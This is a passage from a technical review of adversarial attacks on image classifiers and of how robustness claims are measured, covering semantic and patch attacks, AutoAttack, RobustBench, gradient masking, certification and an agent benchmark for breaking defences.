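On the letters, ordinary PGD examples left the manifold almost at a right angle. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the point on the manifold nearest to such an example, they nearly always got the original image back, which agrees with the dimpled manifold account. On-manifold examples were considerably harder to find. These examples changed the shape or boldness of a character, removed the tail of an 8 or took the collar off a pullover.

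As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the ordinary test error, while the success rate of PGD on networks without adversarial training barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold examples are generalisation errors found by a search. For the synthetic letters this is almost true by definition, because the attack and the test set draw on the same distribution. The more informative result is that the pattern also appeared on handwritten characters and, less clearly, on clothing, where the decoder's images were less realistic.

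### Changing properties that have names

Parametric attacks search over a few properties chosen in advance, such as hue, rotation or nose shape, rather than over the numbers in a generator's latent code, which usually have no predefined meaning.

Hosseini and Poovendran changed only colour. They described each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation and its brightness. They then shifted the hue of the whole picture by one amount $\delta_H$ and the saturation by another, $\delta_S$, without touching the brightness:

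$$x_H^* = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S^* = \text{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x_V^* = x_V.$$

The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts, starting with almost no change in saturation, and stops at the first pair that causes an error. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a VGG-16 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. It also reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 8.4%, which suggests that the colour shifts did not work by adding hidden noise.

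These figures count an attack as successful if any of many attempts fooled the network. The first random hue shift fooled VGG-16 on only about 14% of images, so the network usually classifies a recoloured image correctly, but a search can nearly always find a hue shift that fools it. Hosseini and Poovendran justify the method on the grounds that people tend to name objects by shape more than colour. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, frogs and trucks, but less so for objects that differ mainly in colour, such as lemons and limes.

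*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) altered photographs of faces using networks that edit named attributes. The attack follows the gradient of a classifier's loss back through the editing network to the attribute values, so it can change a person's glasses but not an arbitrary pixel. The target classifier labelled faces male or female with 99.7% accuracy. The table gives its accuracy on 500 altered photographs, alongside the result of trying ten random attribute settings and keeping the worst for the classifier.

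| Attributes that the attack could change | After the search | Worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Five attributes, second editing network | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes, second editing network | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Attacks that could edit more attributes were generally stronger, and random edits had little effect in the first five rows. In the sixth row, random settings fooled the classifier far more often than the search did, so the 70.4% reflects a failed search rather than a robust classifier. The accuracies also count every changed answer as an error, but some edits in the last two rows add a moustache or alter the eyebrows, which might also change how people label the face.

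Joshi and colleagues compared these attacks with several others. Their best attribute attack left 1% accuracy, PGD left 26.2%, and a search over rotations and shifts of the picture left 41%. PGD's result reflects how they ran it more than the strength of pixel attacks in general. The pixel budget was 1.74, apparently on a scale from $-1$ to 1, which covers most of the range from black to white and is enough to turn every face into the same grey square. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0% accuracy with the same budget.

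### Ageing, lighting and pose in face recognition

A face recognition attack published in September 2026 did not fix the attributes beforehand. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, describe an attack called BoundStyle, which uses StyleGAN3, a generator of realistic faces. It first finds a code $l$ that reproduces a person's photograph almost exactly, then searches for a small change $\delta$ that makes the system fail to recognise them:

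$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \beta} \text{sim}\big(F(G(l + \delta)),\ F(x_e)\big).$$

Here $F$ computes a face embedding, sim is usually the cosine similarity and $x_e$ is the system's stored photograph of the person. The formula omits a step that crops and aligns the faces. The search variable, the budget and the objective are all defined in a vector space, so this is an embedding-space attack in every sense of the term.

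To see what the attack changed, the researchers computed the directions along which the vectors $\delta$ varied most and looked at the faces that had moved furthest along each one. The first direction made people look older, with thinner hair and more facial hair. The second changed the lighting and the shape of the nose, the third made faces younger and smoother, the fourth turned the head, and the fifth slightly altered the width of the face. These descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations of five examples per direction, at the largest budget.

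Other evidence supports the view that visible changes caused the errors. Filters that remove noise, such as JPEG compression, improved recognition by at most 6 percentage points under BoundStyle, but by up to 31.5 points under DiffPrivate, an earlier attack built on a diffusion model. DiffPrivate therefore seems to have relied partly on faint pixel noise, even though it searched a generator's codes. BoundStyle also transferred better between recognition models.

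The attack ran for 30 steps on 216 pairs of photographs from the LFW collection and 156 pairs from VGG-Face. The table compares the average accuracy of seven undefended models with the accuracy of 181 volunteers who judged whether two pictures showed the same person.

| Budget $\beta$ | Models, LFW | Models, VGG-Face | People, both collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.2% | 99.0% | about 85% |
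| 1 | 93.1% | 81.3% | 64.8% |
| 1.5 | 86.0% | 72.6% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 74.1% | 59.7% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 45.8% | 37.1% | 33.2% |

The models did worse as the budget grew, but people did even worse at every budget. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest budget as a stress test rather than a realistic attack, but people's accuracy had already dropped by 20 points at the smallest budget. An altered face that people no longer recognise is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and these averages do not show how many of the models' errors were on faces that people still matched.

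### Patches and physical objects

An attacker can also leave most of the picture alone and replace one part of it completely. If a mask $m$ is 1 inside the chosen area and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p,$$

where $p$ is the patch and may contain any valid pixel values. The budget is the area of the mask. This resembles an $\ell_0$ budget, except that the changed pixels lie together and are usually far more numerous. A patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes 3,136 of them. Nothing requires the patch to be faint, and it normally stands out.

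Limiting the area of a change suits attacks on physical objects, because an attacker can attach a sticker but can't adjust every pixel a camera records. A physical patch must also work from different distances and angles and in different light, so attackers optimise its average result over many random backgrounds, positions and distortions. The resulting patch is often universal, meaning it also works on images it was not made for.

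Well-known examples include stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign and printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition. Gilmer and colleagues do not dispute that these attacks work, but they object to papers citing them to justify research on tiny perturbations, since the stickers are easy to see and covering the sign would be easier.

### Adversarial features as a way to study a model

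Noise-like perturbations show that a network can fail but seldom help people work out what else would make it fail. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, wanted attacks that a person could describe in words and then test. They perturbed the internal activations of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. A change inside a generator always produces a picture, unlike a change inside a classifier.

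They inserted the result into images in three ways. A patch was a generated square that covered a sixteenth of a photograph. A region attack replaced the activations at one location inside the generator, which changed one part of a generated picture and blended it in with the rest. For a generalised patch, they cut out the part of the picture that a region attack had changed most, whatever its shape, and pasted it elsewhere. In each case they minimised

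$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\ \text{loss}\big(C(A(x, \delta, t, l)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $C$ is the classifier under attack, a ResNet-50, and $A$ inserts the feature made by perturbation $\delta$ into image $x$ under a random distortion $t$ and, for patches, at a random place $l$. Averaging over all these forces the feature to work almost anywhere.

The term $L_{\text{reg}}$ discourages fine, noisy patterns. In most of the tests it also disguised the feature, by rewarding pictures that looked real, clearly resembled some class and did not resemble the target class. Without a disguise, the search could produce a small picture of the target. The disguise sometimes failed. One patch meant to pass as a crane (the bird) had the colours and pattern of a pufferfish, its target class, and these may have become more prominent when the patch was small.

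Casper and colleagues mostly report the network's average confidence in the target class, not the share of images it misclassified. They made 250 successfully disguised patches with each of several methods and tested each patch on 100 photographs. The older method, which optimises the patch's pixels directly, was the least effective. Pasting in a real photograph of the target class at the same size gave an average confidence of only 0.0024, so the patches did much more than a small picture of the target would.

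For the printed test, they made 100 further patches, chose the ten with the highest confidence and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. Over the 90 photographs, the average confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. Confidence fell by less than half from screen to paper, though only the best ten of the hundred patches were printed. The wide spread means that the patches barely affected many of the photographs. Patches computed on a group of other networks sometimes transferred to ResNet-50 too. Many of the 64 attempts failed, but a sizeable fraction gave an average confidence above 0.1.

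The "copy/paste" experiments tested whether the visible part of a feature was what fooled the network. A patch might look like a coloured ball and still work through some hidden pattern. The procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly.
2. Generate several features, without a disguise, that turn pictures of the first into the second.
3. Look for something in them that resembles a real object.
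4. Paste an ordinary photograph of that object into pictures of the source class.
5. See whether the network now gives the target class.

The features that changed the network's classification from bee to fly contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. Adding a traffic light to one picture changed the output from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. Similarly, the features led the researchers to paste a blue object beside an Indian elephant, which the network then classified as an "African elephant".

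The object in the photograph was not optimised to fool anything, so these errors are good evidence that the network associates the visible feature with the wrong class, though weak evidence of how often it does so. For each pair of classes, Casper and colleagues show the six pictures out of 50 in which confidence in the target class rose most, and for nearly all of the pairs they allowed up to ten pasted objects. The classes were also already similar, which makes them easier to confuse. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept and do not give an overall success rate.

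Casper and colleagues also compared their features with pictures that an older technique generates to activate a class as strongly as possible. The pictures for African elephants contained no extra blue, and those for flies contained little that resembled a traffic light. A likely reason is that the older technique shows what is typical of a class on its own, while the attack finds features that change the model's answer when a bee or an Indian elephant is already in the picture. They made the comparison by eye and for only a few pairs of classes.

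The same features can expose associations that would be undesirable in a deployed system. The features for "barbershop" contained a barber pole's stripes, a sensible clue, but those for "bikini" contained a particular type of skin.

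## How robustness to pixel-bounded attacks is measured

A norm budget makes an attack easy to score because nobody has to label the altered images. When an attack fails, it is harder to tell whether the model is robust or the attack was poor. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

### Robust accuracy as a worst case

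Robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier answers correctly for every perturbation in the permitted set $\Delta$. For $N$ test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The set includes the zero perturbation, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack is also a failure.

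Calculating a model's exact robustness to perturbations within a norm budget is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, as Croce and colleagues note in the RobustBench paper, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Testers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

Suppose a tester runs two attacks separately on 1,000 images. The classifier is still right on 600 images after the first attack and on 620 after the second, but only 550 images are classified correctly in both tests. The measured robust accuracy is 55%, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works on a given image. Reporting the result of either attack alone (60% or 62%), or the average of the two, would overstate the model's robustness.

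Even the 55% is only an upper bound, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists. A third attack could lower the figure but not raise it. Croce and colleagues include a small example in RobustBench's documentation, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and one defended model. PGD left 58% accuracy, a more careful version of PGD left 54%, and adding a second loss function brought it down to 52%. The model's listed accuracy is 59.53%, higher than all three, because a sample of 50 images has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

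### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many inflated scores on PGD's fixed step size, on the cross-entropy loss and on testers who tried only one kind of attack. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in order:

1. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
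2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, again for nine labels.
4. Square Attack, a black-box random search that may query the model 5,000 times per image and uses no gradients.

The first three attacks take 100 iterations per run. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet.

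Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, so the tester chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the allowed perturbation range. At fixed checkpoints (after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 iterations, and so on), it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same.

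The new loss deals with the vanishing cross-entropy gradients that made defensive distillation look robust. Multiplying a network's logits by a large constant is enough to cause them, and it changes none of the network's answers. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides the scale out:

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct label's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If a network outputs logits of 10, 7 and 4 for three classes and the first is correct, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and the DLR loss is $-3/6 = -0.5$. Multiplying the logits by 80, roughly as distillation did, lowers the probability of a wrong label to about $10^{-104}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero, so the cross-entropy gradient disappears, but the DLR loss stays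 at $-0.5$.

In Croce and Hein's tests, the choice of loss affected robust accuracy more than the step size did. Across 43 models with defences against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. The best fixed step size left 54.8% and 50.5%, respectively. Croce and Hein then ran the full suite on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower.

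Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but later attacks have sometimes outperformed it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Besides its $\ell_\infty$ rankings, it has one for $\ell_2$ perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. Croce and colleagues admit only models that AutoAttack can be expected to measure properly, which leads to three restrictions:

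- The model must in general have nonzero gradients with respect to the image. A model that first rounds its input, for example, gives gradient attacks nothing to follow.
- The same image must always produce the same output. Random steps make gradients noisy, and they also blur the definition of robust accuracy, because the answer for one image can change from run to run.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, since computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

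Defences that break these rules can be useful, but most of them only make gradient attacks harder to run. Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained model. The organisers then repeat the evaluation. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that lower accuracy as well.

A model can satisfy all the rules and still appear more robust than it is. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one such model, and AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%. More than ten points of that drop came from Square Attack, after the white-box attacks had finished. This was suspicious because white-box attacks can use the model's gradients and should not do worse than Square Attack, which can't. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever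 Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 percentage points.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Xiao and colleagues' model is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients without removing the errors an attacker could use them to find. Researchers can mask gradients by accident, since any change that makes PGD fail looks like progress. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, a count that *MUTEN* (2021) also cites, and their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

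They used a different technique for each way of hiding the gradient. Rounding pixel values, for instance, gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's answer, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The result is slightly wrong and usually good enough to follow. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of the randomness:

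$$g = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x\, \text{loss}\big(f_{r_j}(x), y\big).$$

The gradient from one random draw may point in almost any direction, while the average over many draws points towards an image that fools the model on most draws. If gradients vanish inside the network, the attacker can change the loss or rewrite the step that makes them vanish in an equivalent form.

Some signs of masking can be seen without knowing anything about the defence. An attacker with a budget of 255/255 can replace any picture with any other, so a working classifier's accuracy should fall to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests networks that read voters' marks, reports one that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with that budget. For the same architecture, only the single-step FGSM reached 0%, and only on one dataset. This is a second sign of masking, because many small steps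 should do at least as well as one large one.

A smaller budget can also show that a reported result is impossible. In a blog post, Carlini discusses a paper that claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. An attack with that budget can turn every digit into the same grey square, and whatever label the classifier gives the square is correct for only about one digit in ten. No defence can therefore score much above 10% against an effective attack, so the attack used in the paper was not working.

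### Adaptive attacks

Standard attacks can miss a weakness that is specific to one defence, so researchers also study how the defence works and design adaptive attacks against it. By 2020 most designers of defences knew they should do this, but that year Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen recent defences, many of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Designers tended to add their own attack to a list of standard ones without aiming it at the part of the defence they relied on to stop attacks.

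Talluri lists two findings from 2025 that show the problem still affects popular methods. Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean a picture before classification, loses its apparent robustness when the attacker computes gradients through the generator correctly and samples its randomness enough times. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

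### A full case: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that, without adversarial training, they had achieved robustness close to the previous best on CIFAR-10 and better than the previous best on CIFAR-100. Their classifier receives several versions of each image at once. For a CIFAR image, these have 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, each with random noise, small shifts, and changes in contrast and colour.

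The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network call a dog a car, many intermediate layers still represent a dog. They therefore trained a classifier on each layer and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no single layer dominates.
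2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gave the class, so that no class wins on one extreme vote.
3. For each class, take the score that ranks $k$-th among the layers, and choose the class for which this is highest.

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the defence kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. With light adversarial training, accuracy rose to about 78% and 51%. Perturbations computed against the model also looked like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness. But the model adds random noise to its input, and RobustBench excludes such models because AutoAttack may not measure their robustness properly.

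In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published an adaptive evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that the randomness and the ensembling both masked gradients. Their attack refined each perturbation over repeated rounds, and the first version of the paper reported accuracy close to zero under this attack.

That result was also wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the code limited each round to 8/255 but measured the limit from the previous round's image and not from the original. The largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and over 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr promptly acknowledged the error. The corrected evaluation used 100 test images per dataset:

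| Dataset | Before the adaptive attack | After the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

With 100 images, chance could move these figures by several points, but it can't explain drops of 51 and 34 points. The attack therefore removed most of the apparent robustness even within the correct budget. Fort objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a quick demonstration version of the defence, which may be why their starting figure for CIFAR-10 is below 72%. He reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, under his own adaptive attack, for a stronger version built on all 54 layers of a larger network. If the true figure is close to 20%, it is less than half of the original claim.

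Fort also questions whether all successful attacks should count. He showed a lecture audience two pictures that had been altered within the budget and that the model had misclassified, together with a short list of labels, and most people chose the model's wrong label. Two pictures and a forced choice are weak evidence. But if the effect were common, some of the recorded failures would be pictures whose correct label had changed, as with Tramèr and colleagues' handwritten 3.

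### The 2019 checklist

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues' 2019 guide to evaluating defences includes a checklist, which in brief asks designers to do the following:

- State a precise threat model, and report accuracy on clean images as well as under attack.
- Attack the defence adaptively, assuming that the attacker knows everything about it.
- Release the code and the trained model.
- Try several kinds of attack, including some that use no gradients and some that transfer from other models.
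- Check that more iterations no longer help, and report the attack's settings.
- Plot accuracy against the budget, and confirm that it falls to the level of guessing or below when the budget is large.
- Confirm that iterative attacks beat single-step ones and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones.
- Combine attacks image by image, as in the example with 550 survivors.

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow this advice could report inflated robustness figures, and this was their main argument for a test that needs no tuning. But designers can overfit their defenses to a fixed test, so RobustBench's maintainers also ask for adaptive attacks.

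### Certification

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It proves that no perturbation within a given budget can change the model's answer for an image, and the bound is the share of images that have such a proof and are classified correctly. If that share is 40% and the model still classifies 55% of images correctly under the best attack, its robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

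The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It builds a new classifier $g$ from an ordinary one, $f$. To classify an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs $f$, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

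$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two terms are 1.28 and $-1.28$, and the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$.

The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of a slightly altered image have nearly the same distribution as those of the original. In the worst case, a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|_2$ lowers $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ and raises $p_B$ by the corresponding amount. A perturbation of length 0.64 moves both by 1.28 standard deviations, so each probability becomes 0.5 and the answers tie. The argument depends only on how often $f$ gives each answer, so it works for a network of any size.

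In practice the tester doesn't know $p_A$ exactly and has to estimate a lower bound from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can only conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that $p_A$ is above about 0.99993. This caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$. More noise raises the cap but makes the pictures harder to classify.

An $\ell_2$ guarantee is also weak against an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 3/255 each produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.64. Covering the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, which at $\sigma = 0.5$ requires $p_A$ to be about 0.9998. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a radius of 0.64 covers a uniform change of less than half of one intensity step.

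Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds out of RobustBench because they are often far below the true robustness. The proof of a lower bound also depends on the program that carries it out being correct. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers, which try to prove robustness guarantees directly from a network's weights.

### The best listed models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. The model is a wide residual network with MeanSparse, a post-training step that suppresses small variations in a network's features. On ImageNet at 4/255, a transformer with MeanSparse leads with 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.8% clean accuracy.

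RobustBench's own tables give lower figures for these models, presumably because they include results from attacks stronger than AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues want the leaderboard to show the best known estimate, which is the lowest figure any valid attack has produced.

| Benchmark | MeanSparse, AutoAttack only | MeanSparse, RobustBench's tables | Best model in RobustBench's tables | Its clean accuracy |
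|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% | 78.62% |

MeanSparse leads all four rankings under AutoAttack but none of them in RobustBench's tables. The tables include six pairs of models that appear to differ only in whether they use MeanSparse, and in every pair the model without it has higher robust accuracy. MeanSparse seems to have made AutoAttack less effective without making the models more robust. If so, the better estimates of state-of-the-art robust accuracy are 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.68% on ImageNet.

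Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily but slowly. The best entries in the tables scored 59.5% in 2019, 65.9% in 2020, 66.6% in 2021, 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024, while an undefended network scores 0%. Bunzel found no RobustBench model more recent than 2024, so the ranking may be missing newer work.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on defences usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not what the model would have scored without the defence. Bunzel calculated the difference between accuracy with and without the defence for 186 RobustBench models, using published results for standard classifiers. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

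| Benchmark | Models | Against the best standard model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against the same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The comparison with the best standard model mixes the effect of the defence with other differences, since the best classifiers often have newer designs or more training data. The last column isolates the effect of the defence better, but on CIFAR-100 it covers only ten models. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable of the four because Bunzel had a direct match for all 30 models. However, he used results from the original training recipes, and using standard models trained with newer recipes would probably widen the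 gap.

These averages include old models. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 trail the best standard model by 5.9 points in clean accuracy, and the top ten on ImageNet trail by 13.1. (One figure caption in the paper puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, which contradicts both the paper's tables and RobustBench's.)

As Goodfellow pointed out, whether robustness justifies lower accuracy on clean images depends on how often someone attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best standard classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right and can be expected to get almost none right under attack. The most robust model gets 93.7% right on clean images and 73.7% under attack, so it makes fewer errors only if attackers alter at least 7% of the images. On ImageNet, where the best standard model gets 91% of clean images right, the threshold is 17%.

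### AI agents that break defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason weak defences survive. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can carry out these attacks. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and must produce images that defeat the defence. A program can easily check the result by measuring the defence's accuracy on those images.

Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers for real defences and kept 211 that had public code and differed enough from each other to be worth including. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use similar ideas in cleaner code.

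In the first version of the paper, from early 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises and 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them but only 54% of the exercises. The exercises are published defences rewritten for clarity, so messy research code seems to account for much of the gap between the two sets.

Some of the real defences already had published attacks, which a model could have seen in training. This probably made little difference to the early scores, since giving an agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its results. An agent's success doesn't prove that the original defence was bad, because the benchmark may run a simplified version of it or use poor settings. All these scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

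## How embedding-space and semantic attacks should be judged

With a small pixel budget, testers don't have to relabel the altered images. They can also compare the success rates of attacks that use the same norm and budget, because those attacks search the same set of images. Neither advantage applies to an attack that searches a generator's latent codes or limits the change in an embedding instead of in pixels.

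### Why budgets in different latent spaces have no common unit

Suppose a generator $G$ turns a code $z$ into a picture. A second generator, $G'(z) = G(z/10)$, makes the same pictures, but their codes are ten times as far apart. A code budget of 0.1 on the first generator therefore allows the same pictures as a budget of 1 on the second. Generators trained separately differ in more complicated ways, and no single factor converts one budget into the other.

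The problem also arises inside a single network. Xu, Tao and Zhang, in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, describe an attack that changes pixels but limits how far each activation in a chosen layer may move. They first tried one fixed limit for the whole layer, and the pictures came out very noisy. Activations have different ranges, and even for one unit, a change of 1 can mean something quite different at a value of 0 than at 15. So they set the limit by rank. If $C_i(a)$ is the share of training images on which unit $i$ has a value below $a$, the new value $a'$ must satisfy

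$$C_i^{-1}\big(\max(C_i(a) - \epsilon,\, 0)\big)\ \leq\ a'\ \leq\ C_i^{-1}\big(\min(C_i(a) + \epsilon,\, 1)\big).$$

If a unit's values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a value of 0 may move by about 0.25 in either direction. A value of 2 may fall to 1.16 or rise by any amount, because fewer than 10% of images have higher values. This makes the limit fairer between units, but it still depends on the network, the layer and the training images.

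Xu and colleagues warn that attacks in different spaces may not be comparable, and use human judgement as a common scale. They showed 252 people an original and an altered picture for five seconds and asked which looked unreal. The study covered 37 attack settings, with 100 pairs each. Against an adversarially trained network, one setting of their attack succeeded on 97% of images, and people took the altered picture for the real one 36% of the time (50% would mean they could not tell). A pixel attack that people found about as convincing succeeded on only 37%. But this scale measures how natural a picture looks. A flawless photograph of a different animal would also score well, so the study does not replace a check on labels.

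### What an evaluation has to supply instead

Four things do the work that the pixel budget did:

- Human labels for the altered images. Without a label-preserving budget, only people can tell whether the model made a mistake. They should not see the original, the intended label or the model's answer, and they need an option for "unclear", because a forced choice hides doubt.
- A stated search space, including the generator or edits, the range of each parameter and the number of attempts. In Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack, a single random shift usually failed, but a long search nearly always succeeded. A success rate without the number of attempts could describe either result.
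- A baseline of unattacked generated images. If a classifier already gets 15 of 100 ordinary generated pictures wrong, an attack that leaves 50 errors has added 35. The baseline also tests the people, who made mistakes in Shapira and colleagues' face study even before any attack.
- A success criterion fixed in advance. Otherwise a researcher can try several thresholds, questions or lists of accepted answers and report whichever gives the highest rate, without having improved the attack.

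### Correcting a success rate for changed labels

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and the model gives a new answer on 80 of the resulting pictures. People then look at those 80 and say that 30 no longer show the original class. The valid success rate is

$$\frac{80 - 30}{100} = 50\%.$$

The denominator stays at 100 because the attacker made 100 attempts. Dividing by 80 instead gives 62.5%, the share of fooling pictures that are valid, which measures the search, not the model's robustness. The model may even have been right on some of the 30 discarded pictures, for example by answering "tower" after an edit turned a church into a tower.

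Checking only the 80 pictures can also miss errors. Suppose people say that 5 of the other 20 show a new class too. The model kept its old answer on those 5, so it made five over-invariance errors and disagrees with people on at least 55 pictures in all. The over-invariance errors belong in a separate column because the attack was not designed to find them.

The rule for combining labels also matters. Suppose three people each have an independent 80% chance of accepting a doubtful picture. A majority vote accepts it 90% of the time, while requiring all three to agree accepts it 51% of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore counts fewer doubtful pictures as successes, but it also discards some real successes.

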